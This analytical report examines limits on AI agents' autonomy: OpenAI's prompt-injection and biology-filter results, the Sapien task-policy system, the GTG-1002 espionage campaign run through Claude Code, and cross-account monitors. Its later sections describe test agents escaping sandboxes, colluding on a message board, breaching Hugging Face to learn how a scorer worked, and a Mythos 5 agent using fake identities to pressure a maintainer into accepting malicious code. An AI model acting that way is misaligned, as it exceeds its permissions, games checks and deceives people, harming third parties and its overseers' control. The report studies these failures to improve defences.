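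OpenAI's tests of how well the model resists prompt injection by itself are the best argument for limits outside the model. The agent ignored 99.5 per cent of malicious instructions in artificial examples of text web pages. In the visual browser, it resisted 78 per cent of attempts to steal data already in the conversation, but only 67 per cent of attempts to steal data it had to fetch. The best version of Operator, OpenAI's earlier browsing agent, resisted 75 per cent of attempts of the second kind.

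About a third of the attacks in the hardest set worked on the model, and OpenAI relied on its other protections to stop them. It did not publish how many attacks those protections stopped. The terminal restrictions probably helped, since they closed one route for sending data out, but data could still leave through the browser.

### Content filters for biology

OpenAI relied mainly on controlling content to guard against malicious users. It trained the model to refuse harmful tasks and added a two-stage biology filter. A fast classifier picks out material related to biology, and a slower reasoning model then decides whether it is dangerous. Both check the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and its final answers. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught 96 per cent of biology-related material. The reasoning model caught 84 per cent of the dangerous material in a deliberately difficult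 set, and about a third of the items it flagged were harmless.

Before launch, the UK AI Security Institute found seven universal jailbreaks that worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI patched them all. The institute had help that a criminal would not have, including the filter's written policy and the reasoning model's internal notes.

OpenAI expected that anyone using the agent to cause severe biological harm would have to question it for weeks or months. That would give a provider time to notice the misuse, even if the agent gave some harmful answers. To test this, OpenAI ran two days of its testers' traffic through its enforcement process, which flagged every active tester for human review. Staff then banned their accounts.

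Most of the biological danger seems to have come from the agent's answers rather than its actions. Seven experts each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse requests. They rated it about as good as a specialist at retrieving information and solving laboratory problems, but weaker at tasks that required it to operate tools, possibly because of technical faults.

Web access did make a difference, however. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, chose ten very hard questions that depend on searching the scientific literature. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's o3 model averaged 1.5. The product appeared to change during two other tests, when it stopped carrying out long chains of searches and calculations and began to answer after a single step of about 15 seconds. Its scores then fell below o3's. The change was in effect a strict limit on autonomy, so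 this unplanned comparison suggests that such a limit would have removed some biological capability, though the two tests had only 20 questions between them.

OpenAI also tested whether a pre-launch version of ChatGPT agent helped people without training in biology answer questions about producing and using two dangerous substances. Participants had an hour and used either ordinary resources, such as search engines, or those resources and the agent. On one quiz, the average score was 44.7 per cent without the agent and 50.5 per cent with it. On the other, the average was 37.8 per cent without the agent and 36.9 per cent with it. By Vaccaro and colleagues' measure, those are uplift ratios of 1.13 and 0.98, both close to 1, which would mean no effect. But the agent's safeguards were on during the test, so we can't tell from the result whether the model lacked the knowledge or the filters blocked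 it.

### Which limits OpenAI has relaxed

OpenAI warned in the system card that it might revisit watch mode, the terminal restrictions and the lack of memory. It has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent and directs users to ChatGPT Work, which it launched on 9 July 2026. All three limits appear looser in its newer agents.

Watch mode has changed the most. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for 25 August 2026 state that users can give ChatGPT Work a task on a website where they are signed in and then "step away while it keeps working". The agent can also stay signed in for later tasks. OpenAI has replaced constant supervision with other protections. *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explains that a second model checks sign-in requests for phishing, and that the agent's model never sees the password typed into the sign-in form. The agent asks before visiting a new website, unless the user changes that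 setting.

Chico State's *ChatGPT Work*, a California university guide, describes the product as able to run code with internet access. That suggests fewer restrictions than the old terminal had, though some may remain. OpenAI has also brought back memory. In September 2026 it introduced always-on agents called dots, which share one memory across the ChatGPT app and text messages. The original agent may have regained its memory earlier. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* lists chat history and stored memories among the things it could access, but that entry may describe ChatGPT in general.

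Of the restrictions on ChatGPT agent, the requirement to confirm certain actions has lasted longest. ChatGPT Work still asks the user for confirmation before it makes a payment or completes a booking. The rule is more flexible for agents that companies build for their own staff. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* says that actions that change data need a person's approval by default, but the agent's author can change this.

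OpenAI has also reduced how often ChatGPT asks to use connected health data. In September it made "Allow low-risk actions" the default setting for new connections, unless users have chosen otherwise for their plugins. It explained that more than 70 per cent of people using the health feature already let ChatGPT use their data without asking each time. Supervision makes an agent much less convenient, so there is likely to be pressure to relax limits that depend on it, even when they work.

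### A separate policy for each task

ChatGPT agent's terminal restrictions were the same for every task. A fixed rule like this is bound to be too loose for some tasks and too strict for others. An agent asked to pay a refund needs to be able to send money, but one asked to summarize an inbox does not. Applying least privilege to agents therefore means setting permissions for each task.

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a system, developed mostly at Google, that does this in three steps:

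1. Before the agent starts, a separate language model turns the user's request into a policy. This model sees only the request and the tools' documentation, so a malicious web page cannot influence it.
2. Whenever the agent proposes a tool call, software outside the agent's model compares the call with the policy and with what the agent has already done.
3. If the policy permits the call, it goes ahead. Otherwise the software denies it and tells the agent which rule it broke, so that the agent can try something else.

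Suppose a user asks the agent to refund the person who sent them money last week. A simple list of permitted tools would include reading transactions and sending money, so a hijacked agent could send any amount to anyone. Sapien can require the agent to read the transactions first, and then block any payment unless both the recipient and the amount appear in last week's records.

Sapien can't turn some requests into a full policy in advance. If the user asks the agent to do everything on an online to-do list, the first policy allows it only to fetch the list. Sapien then writes more rules based on the list's contents. This keeps permissions narrow but makes the list as important as the original request, because anyone who can edit the list can change what the policy allows.

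Ordinary code also can't judge whether an email faithfully summarizes a document. Sapien can ask another language model yes-or-no questions like this. An attacker might deceive that model, but would still have to satisfy the fixed rules about who receives the email and what the agent must read first.

### Attacks prevented and work lost

Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien on the benchmarks AgentDojo, which has short tasks in simulated offices, banks and travel services, and Toolathlon, which has longer tasks and gives agents access to more than 600 tools. They assumed that an attacker already had full control of the agent and could fool every yes-or-no check. An attack counted as prevented only if the policy left no sequence of tool calls that would achieve the attack's goal, so an agent without a policy would prevent no attacks.

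| | AgentDojo, four models | Toolathlon, Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 97 | 108 |
| Attacks prevented by a list of permitted tools | 83–87% | 32% |
| Attacks prevented by Sapien | 93–95% | 65% |
| Useful work lost with Sapien | 1–5 tasks | Success rate within 4% of the rate without a policy |
| Average time per task without a policy | 12–62 seconds | 548 seconds |
| Average time per task with Sapien | 66–144 seconds | 679 seconds |

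Sapien prevented a smaller share of attacks on Toolathlon because the attacks there misuse tools that the task itself needs. In one, the agent has to compile interview feedback, and the attacker wants it to change a candidate's rejection to a strong recommendation. A policy can ensure that the agent writes to the correct file, but a fixed rule can't check whether the feedback is true. Attacks like this, which can be recognised only by what the text means, make up more than 80 per cent of those Sapien failed to prevent on each benchmark.

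Another attack in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeds if the agent just includes a certain sentence in its answer. This requires no tool call, so a tool policy can't prevent it. It accounts for 36 per cent of the attacks that still worked on the benchmark. A tool policy also can't stop the agent from telling a malicious user a dangerous fact.

Useful work failed mostly because the model that wrote the policy had to guess what the agent would find. In one case, the model expected a hotel called "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed it as "London Luxury". On Toolathlon, agents got past 84 per cent of denials within one retry. On AgentDojo, only 31 per cent of denied calls were followed by a permitted one. The denied call on AgentDojo was usually the task's main action, such as changing a payment, so the agent had no other way to finish.

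These results apply to agents with narrow tools. Checking the recipient and amount of a payment is easy, but predicting what an arbitrary program will do is much harder. Tiffany and colleagues removed a general tool for running Python code from every agent on Toolathlon, and required Sapien's policies to specify which terminal commands were acceptable. A product that lets an agent run any code with internet access would be harder to protect this way.

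### Permitted actions that leak data together

Permissions can also fail when each one is reasonable by itself. For example, an office agent that prepares a sales report needs to read the customer database and send email. If it reads confidential records and then emails somebody outside the company, it may have leaked them. A list of permitted tools can prevent this only by removing one of the two tools, and the agent needs both to do its job.

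A filter that checks each email separately may miss the leak too. It could recognise an identity number, but it may have no way to know that an ordinary-looking sentence came from a confidential record. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that companies should instead judge an agent's *path*, the sequence of steps it has taken so far. They define a policy as a function that estimates the chance that the next step will break a rule:

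chance of violation = f(agent, path so far, proposed step, state of the organisation)

Ordinary permissions are a special case in which the agent's earlier actions make no difference. Suppose a company puts the chance of a violation at 0.1 per cent when an agent emails an outsider without having read anything confidential, and at 20 per cent when it has. If the company accepts up to 5 per cent, it allows the first email and blocks the second. It could instead send the second email to a person for approval. Kaptein and colleagues share Shavit and colleagues' doubts about frequent approvals, and would reserve them for selected cases like this.

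The framework also covers several agents working for the same organisation. Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank that keeps its advisers and traders apart so that confidential information about deals does not affect trading. An adviser's agent reads about a deal and then gives a task to a trader's agent. Each agent stays within its own permissions, but together they may pass information from advisers to traders. Only a system with access to both agents' paths would detect this. Sapien writes a policy for one task at a time, so it could miss a leak spread over two tasks.

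Judging paths answers the database example convincingly, but the paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Its authors also have ties to a vendor, Kyvvu. The method depends on how well a company can estimate the chance of a violation, which Kaptein and colleagues list as an open problem. A crude rule, such as a ban on outside email after the agent reads customer records, would also prevent it from answering customers.

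Sapien's results come closest to testing whether considering earlier steps helps, because its policies do this and a list of permitted tools does not. On Toolathlon, Sapien prevented twice as many attacks as the list. Some of that gain must come from its rules about the details of each call, such as the recipient of a payment, so the figures don't show how much considering earlier steps contributed.

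### Hijacked agents, mistaken agents and malicious users

Tool permissions work best when the user is honest, because the user's request is then a reliable guide to what the agent should do. If an attacker hijacks the agent through a web page, the attacker's goal will often require a tool call unrelated to the request. Many of the agent's own mistakes also involve unrelated tool calls. Tiffany and colleagues mention a browsing agent that couldn't find what it was looking for, so it collected the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails. A policy that allowed only searching would have stopped the emails. Permissions don't help if the user asks for the wrong thing, such as deleting a file they meant to keep.

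A malicious user who asks Sapien's agent to run a scam will get a policy that permits the steps the scam needs. Tiffany and colleagues deliberately leave such requests to the model's safety training and to content moderation. Asking the user to confirm each email doesn't help either, because a scammer will confirm them all.

Limits on tools can still restrict a malicious user if the provider hosts the tools and sets the limits regardless of what the user wants. ChatGPT agent's terminal could make only certain downloads, so nobody could use it to send attack traffic to another company's server. The website blocks also applied to everyone. OpenAI also lists watch mode as a protection against harmful requests, but does not explain how it would help. It probably helps mainly because one person can supervise only a few agents at a time.

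This protection ends when the work leaves the provider's computers. A user can copy a program the agent wrote and run it elsewhere. Customers who run their own agent loops also supply the tools, and ChatGPT Work can now use files and applications on the user's computer with the user's permission. Even when the provider hosts the tools, the protection depends on keeping them isolated, and that isolation has failed in some of OpenAI's own tests.

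OpenAI could not rely on tool limits alone, even while it hosted everything, because ChatGPT agent had a general browser. A dedicated payment tool would be easy to switch off, but a transfer made in a browser is a series of clicks like any other, so blocking it requires recognising what the clicks are for. OpenAI told the agent not to carry out certain financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, and trained the model to refuse them. In tests, the model refused 89 per cent of these high-stakes requests, down from 98 per cent for the best version of Operator.

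## The GTG-1002 espionage campaign and misuse divided into small tasks

Limits like those on ChatGPT agent's tools do not restrict hackers who run their own tools and use an AI company's servers only to run the model. The best-documented case is a campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and described two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic calls the group of hackers GTG-1002 and says the Chinese state sponsored them.

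### What the AI did and what people decided

The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, inside their own software. That software gave tasks to groups of Claude agents, tracked each attack and collected the results. The software divided the work so that each request looked harmless by itself.

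Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, such as surveying networks, testing stolen passwords and sorting data. People chose the targets and decided when to move from surveying a network to breaking in, whether to use stolen credentials to go further, and which data to take.

The report gives two examples of how the time was split. In the first, agents spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. In the second, agents spent two to six hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, and a person spent five to 20 minutes. The human share was between about 1 and 14 per cent. Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude, so it inferred the overall figure from the speed, volume and pattern of the requests. At the peak, several requests arrived per second, far faster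 than anyone could type.

The model also slowed the hackers down by often overstating its findings and sometimes inventing them. It reported having login details that did not work, and presented public information as an important discovery. The hackers had to check its results carefully, and Anthropic considers this still an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. That obstacle should shrink as models become more reliable.

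Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. It investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying victims and the authorities. The response came too late to prevent all the damage, and the group seems to have passed some of its access to other teams for longer operations. Anthropic then improved its cyber classifiers and began work on detecting autonomous attacks earlier. The broader classifiers on Fable 5 followed in June 2026.

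### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Several security researchers criticised the report for its lack of evidence. Kevin Beaumont, quoted by CyberScoop, objected that it had no *indicators of compromise*, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same intruder has entered their systems. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* said the report gave no indication of how Anthropic had identified the group. Daniel Card called the whole thing a "marketing stunt", according to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry said China does not support hacking.

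These critics are right that outsiders cannot check the main claims, because Anthropic holds the logs and published neither the requests nor the evidence for its attribution. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in seeming capable and vigilant. Its later threat reports do include indicators of compromise for several other groups.

Beaumont also pointed out that the techniques were standard ones that defenders already knew how to detect. This criticism weakens the report less, because Anthropic itself says that the group relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source security tools. It considers the way the AI combined them to be new. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a later study by three Anthropic employees, makes the same point. It gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100, although the group used only 30 distinct techniques, fewer than several low-risk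 attackers. The scoring system is Anthropic's own, so the score does not independently confirm the original report.

The most important doubt about Anthropic's account concerns autonomy. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports that some researchers had found that agents could not yet complete tasks with many steps without human help. This objection has weakened, because five months later Claude Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated company network without any help. That result makes Anthropic's account more plausible, but it can't show what an older model did in September 2025.

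### Whether autonomy limits would have stopped the campaign

Anthropic does not discuss what a cap on agents, running time or tools would have achieved, so the answers here are inferences from the facts it reports.

A cap on subagents would probably have slowed the campaign, because the agents worked on several targets at once, keeping a separate record for each. If the two examples are typical, the stages they cover took between three and ten hours of agent work per target. Attacking 30 targets one at a time would then take 90 to 300 hours, or roughly four to 12 days of continuous work. This crude estimate may be too high, because most intrusions failed and never reached the database stage, or too low, because the examples leave out other stages and the reported hours may already include agents working in parallel. A delay of a week or two would have given Anthropic more time to notice,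 but it would hardly deter an intelligence service. The cap would also have had to cover the whole group, because Anthropic banned more than one account, and a limit of one agent per account would still have allowed several agents.

A cap on the length of each run, even one hour, would mostly have spread the same work over more sessions. The longest stretch in the examples is six hours, and the group's own software stored the state of each attack and resumed it in new sessions over several days. The 30-million-token minimum that AISI found for its simulated network covered the entire attack, not each session. A limit on the group's total tokens would have been more of an obstacle, but Anthropic would have had to know which accounts belonged to the group. The periodic human review that Shavit and colleagues proposed would have changed little, because the hackers were already reviewing the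 work at each major step.

A limit on tools would have done little, because GTG-1002 kept its tools on its own machines and connected them to Claude through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to other software. Anthropic therefore could not refuse the tool calls. The campaign might have been stopped in this form if Claude had been available only in a closed product, with a restricted terminal like ChatGPT agent's. People would then have had to run the commands themselves, and the group would have lost most of its speed. But programmers use Claude Code because it works with their own files and tools, so this limit would have removed much of the product's value.

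Even a closed product might reduce the danger less than expected. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Four-fifths had misused Claude Code. Yet the accounts that used only the chat interface had about the same risk scores as those that used only coding agents or only the API. This is only weak evidence that tools make no difference, because attackers chose the interface that suited them. The scores also measure how worrying a case is rather than how much damage it did.

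### Why checks on one conversation miss divided work

A filter that checks one conversation at a time must either let through the parts of an attack that look routine or block a lot of legitimate work too.

A filter that judges each conversation separately wastes information. Suppose that 5 per cent of honest conversations look mildly suspicious, compared with 50 per cent of the conversations in an attack. A filter that blocked every mildly suspicious conversation would block one honest conversation in 20 and still let half of the attack through. A monitor that looked at ten related conversations together, and flagged the group if at least five seemed suspicious, would catch 62 per cent of attacks and wrongly flag only about one honest group in 16,000.

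Real results would be worse because the calculation treats each conversation as independent. Ten honest conversations about network security would probably all look suspicious for the same reason. The calculation also takes as given which ten conversations belong together, and finding them among millions of others is the hard part.

An attacker can evade a per-account cap by splitting work across accounts, just as they can evade a per-conversation filter by splitting it across conversations. Ten accounts provide ten times the allowance while each stays within its limit. If the access is stolen, the work counts against the victim's allowance. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a political hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on API keys (credentials that give software access to a model) stolen from Anthropic's customers. With a cap, the attacker still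 needs another account each time they reach the limit, whereas one account may be enough for the whole task if a filter cannot recognise its pieces.

### Combining weak signals across accounts

Providers can respond by looking for patterns that span many accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that does this while requests are still coming in. It works in four steps:

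1. An ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score, based on that conversation alone.
2. The system converts the conversation into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and places it in a cluster with similar conversations from other users.
3. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious conversations. Several moderate scores can add up to enough evidence for a closer look, even if none would be enough alone.
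4. A language model then reads the suspicious conversations together and decides whether to allow or refuse the current request.

The system compares each new request with a summary of each cluster rather than with every past conversation, and it rarely runs the compute-heavy fourth step. As a result, about 99 per cent of requests have almost no extra delay. The system also groups conversations by the work they involve, so it does not need to identify the account owners.

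To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues built an attack from Lin and colleagues' ARTEMIS scaffold and applied it to hacking exercises. A lead agent knew the goal, while the subagents saw only their own tasks. An ordinary monitor caught this attack only 20 per cent of the time, although it caught nearly every attack divided up within a single conversation.

They then mixed the attacks into ordinary traffic, with 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, which may be why the ordinary monitor did better here than in the first test.

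| Honest conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Honest conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 85.0% | 4.30% |

Monitoring across accounts was a clear but moderate improvement over ordinary monitoring. At the same rate of false alarms, the share of attacks it caught in the heavier traffic was about 11 percentage points higher. To catch 85 per cent of attacks, it refused fewer than half as many honest conversations as the ordinary monitor did. It also tended to catch attacks earlier. On a measure that reflects the slowest detections, it caught them after about 25 harmful steps, compared with 37 for an ordinary monitor that caught fewer attacks.

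The false alarms would be a serious problem in a real service. Brown and colleagues give an example with 272 harmful conversations among 27,200 honest ones. Refusing 1.47 per cent of the honest conversations means about 400 false alarms, more than the number of harmful conversations, and refusing 4.30 per cent means about 1,170. A large provider probably has far more than 100 honest conversations for each harmful one, and the monitor's advantage narrowed as honest traffic grew. The honest traffic in the test also came mostly from programming and web tasks. Security professionals, whose work looks much more like an attack, would presumably set off more alarms.

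Six testers then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months, knowing exactly how it worked. They sometimes got parts of one attack sorted into different clusters, which delayed review, and Brown and colleagues changed the design in response. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreak attempts, because people tend to try variations of the same approach from several accounts. Brown and colleagues accept that an attacker who puts enough effort into disguise can still hide some evidence and complete part of a task.

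A provider's monitor also covers only that provider's traffic. In the test attack, the lead agent was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that an attacker could run elsewhere, so the monitor covered only its GPT-5.2 subagents. The lead model solved none of the ten hard exercises alone. It solved 37 per cent with up to ten subagents, but only 20 per cent with up to 20. A cap on subagents set well above ten would therefore not have hindered the attacker in this test, though ten exercises are too few to establish where a cap would start to matter.

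Monitoring of this kind could make autonomy limits more effective. If a provider can recognise that 20 accounts are working on the same project, it can give them one shared allowance instead of 20 separate ones. Brown and colleagues did not test this. Shared allowances would also produce false alarms, but slowing an honest customer for a few hours does less harm than refusing the work or banning the account.

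### How autonomous real attacks have become

GTG-1002 was unusual in 2025. Of the 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, only 54 (6.5 per cent) used AI for lateral movement. Most attackers wanted help with preparation, such as writing malware. But the share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. Better detection may explain part of the increase, and the sample includes only accounts for which Anthropic had enough detail.

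By September 2026 Anthropic reported that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every type of attacker it investigated. The cases date from December 2025 to August 2026:

- People suspected of links to the criminal group ShinyHunters extracted more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 companies' cloud accounts, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work.
- A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about 50 organisations, with lead agents that divided work among many subagents. It also had 13 agents collecting public documents on a schedule, with nobody attending to them.
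- The political hacker with the stolen keys, apparently working alone, targeted 42 organisations and got inside at least 14 of them. GTG-1002, with a state behind it, had managed only a handful out of about 30.

None of the hacking cases involved Fable 5 or the Mythos models. This is consistent with Fable 5's cyber filter working, but the model was on sale for only about two of the nine months, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it finds.

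People still make the decisions that matter most to them. In Anthropic's cases they usually picked the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. A Russian espionage group automated much of its work but had a person make each targeting decision. Anthropic also warns that more autonomy doesn't necessarily mean more harm. Autonomy makes attacks faster, cheaper and more numerous, but in several of the most serious cases a person directed every step, so limits on unattended work would have done little to prevent them.

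The FBI describes a similar division of labour. Its *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) warns about ARTEX, a free program that runs hacking agents with little human input once somebody has set the goal. Some intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The FBI reports that attackers with minimal expertise can use the program on several targets at once. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a second FBI notice on 5 December stressed that people still choose the targets and supervise the runs. That notice did not give the number of incidents.

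The scale of the problem is hard to judge from such warnings, which changed within weeks. In early November, British officials said that AI was uncovering far more software flaws but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting them (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the country's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) adds that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. *Synthetic APTs* (2026), however, cites a Google report of the first documented case of AI developing an attack program for a previously unknown flaw.

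Any one provider's caps or filters would miss many of these attacks. The FBI found that attackers who use ARTEX mostly choose Chinese models, especially the cheap DeepSeek Flash family, which showed no noticeable safeguards when the attackers described the work as security testing. The NCSC likewise blames cheap open-weight models and illegal resellers. It considers the current tools easy to detect because agents try everything quickly and set off many alarms, but it warns that future tools may be designed for stealth.

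## The Hugging Face break-in and agents that exceeded their limits

In the GTG-1002 campaign, people chose the targets and approved each major step. In July 2026, without being asked to, AI agents taking a test for OpenAI broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI had tried to confine the agents by restricting their tools and network access on its own computers, the same type of limit it used for ChatGPT agent's terminal.

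### A hacking test without the usual safeguards

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can write a working exploit for a given software flaw. OpenAI wanted to find the limit of its models' abilities, so it switched off the classifiers that block hacking by ordinary customers. The agents also ran without the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model gets in OpenAI's products, and without *auto-review*, in which a second model checks risky tool calls before they run. Some agents had token budgets far larger than any available to customers.

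OpenAI relied on isolation instead. Each agent worked in a *sandbox*, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from the internet and from other agents. But the agents needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them all access to one internal service that supplied it, and they got out through that service.

The agents had begun misusing the service two months earlier. In May, during training, some agents could not finish their tasks because files were missing, and they started leaving notes for one another on the service. By 26 May some had reached the internet through it, and an OpenAI team noticed both the notes and the internet access around that time. On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

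On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic crashed the service. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. By the end of the next day, agents had reached the internet again and set up a new message board.

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and shared them on the board. Over the next three days, agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's live systems, copied four private code repositories and gained administrator access to part of its computing infrastructure. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. It replaced the affected credentials, tightened its controls and informed law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, while investigating a separate alert about its research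 computers, and made this public the next day.

### Why 700 agents joined

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

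Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents had quickly found a way to produce the correct answers without doing the work, but they expected an automated scorer to check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

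OpenAI had told each agent to use only one specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined it because it would help the group's research and because they were inclined to help their peers.

More than 90 per cent of the agents active on the board during the attack took part. Anderson suggests that these agents may have been unusually willing to join, because agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The investigation had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. Wijk and colleagues caught it making errors and expect they missed others.

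### What limits on number and length might have changed

OpenAI found that the longer agents could work, the more likely they were to join the message board. Some had budgets that let them run for days. Shorter runs would probably have reduced participation, but they would have made the test less useful for measuring what the models could do.

The number of agents also matters, because each one is another chance for a sandbox to fail. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping. With 100 agents, the chance that at least one escapes is about 1 per cent. With 20,000 agents, it is about 86 per cent, and the agent that escapes can then tell the others. Running the same 20,000 agents in small batches would not change the total chance of an escape, but it would give staff time to notice the first one and repair the flaw.

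Sharing seems to have helped these agents much more than it helped the 45 agents in Anthropic's search for software flaws. One agent found the credentials and then a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, another reproduced the method and shared it on the board, and a third got its own code running on those servers. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents took risks so that the others could learn from the result, even though those risks would probably make them fail their own tasks.

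By the morning of 12 July, many of the runs had ended, including those of all the central coordinators Wijk and colleagues identified in the attack. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, partly because the agents had found little that would help them fool the scorer. A run can end when the agent submits its answer or uses up its budget, so it is unclear how much the budgets contributed to the decline.

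Limiting the length of each run also does not erase what the agent leaves behind. On 19 July, agents using a different internal model found material from the earlier attack and used it to regain administrator access to the software service. GTG-1002 had similarly carried its attacks from one session to the next. For a length limit to be effective, the provider has to clear shared storage between runs as well as stop the agents.

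### Would OpenAI's product safeguards have prevented it?

In its technical report, OpenAI states that the safeguards on its products would have detected the incident. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, contains the stronger claim that they would have prevented it. OpenAI bases this on tests it ran afterwards:

- Its cyber classifiers would have flagged the high-risk answers in ExploitGym as unsafe.
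- Agents' tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure fell to less than 1 per cent of its previous level when they ran with the system prompt and scaffold of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.
- Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run that OpenAI checked.

OpenAI calls the second and third results preliminary. Wijk and colleagues did not check any of them, because the effectiveness of safeguards was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI.

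The claim is probably right for these particular agents, but the classifier result is less impressive than it sounds. ExploitGym's tasks require exploits, so a filter against hacking would have prevented the break-in by blocking the test itself, since it would also have flagged agents that were doing what OpenAI wanted.

Filters on users' requests are not built for this kind of danger. OpenAI's request was legitimate, and the harm came from how the agents tried to fulfil it. To catch that, a monitor has to compare an agent's actions with what its assignment allows. Auto-review comes closer, since it examines tool calls before they run. A cyber filter may still help if the agent's misconduct involves hacking.

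Detection also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June the staff on call let the run continue. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of agents' written reasoning. It says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

OpenAI also restricted what its agents can reach. It removed the software service from the research environment and barred the riskiest work from any direct or indirect connection to the internet, apart from a controlled service that supplies stored copies of web pages. Two separate layers of network controls now enforce this, so a single flaw should not be enough for an agent to escape. *Path to Astra* adds that OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back one large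 run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes similar restrictions for Astra, which was not involved in the break-in. OpenAI's plan does not cap the number of agents or how long they run.

Astra, the newer model, also behaved better in a test based on the incident. OpenAI gave models some of ExploitGym's hardest tasks in a simulated environment, along with tempting targets that were off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test after learning what had gone wrong, so it may not reveal new problems.

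### Open internet access at the UK AI Security Institute

AISI had a smaller incident later in July while comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models in 122 runs. The agents did not have to escape from anything, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access to download tools, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

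AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. These rates are a poor guide to how often the models would misbehave elsewhere, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

In the most serious case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press a volunteer maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. The agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had created.

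AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to use the internet only for downloads, because it thought models that had been through safety training did not need such instructions. An error in the task description also led some agents to conclude that they could not solve the challenge without going beyond its scope. The error does not explain every case, since agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had all the information they needed.

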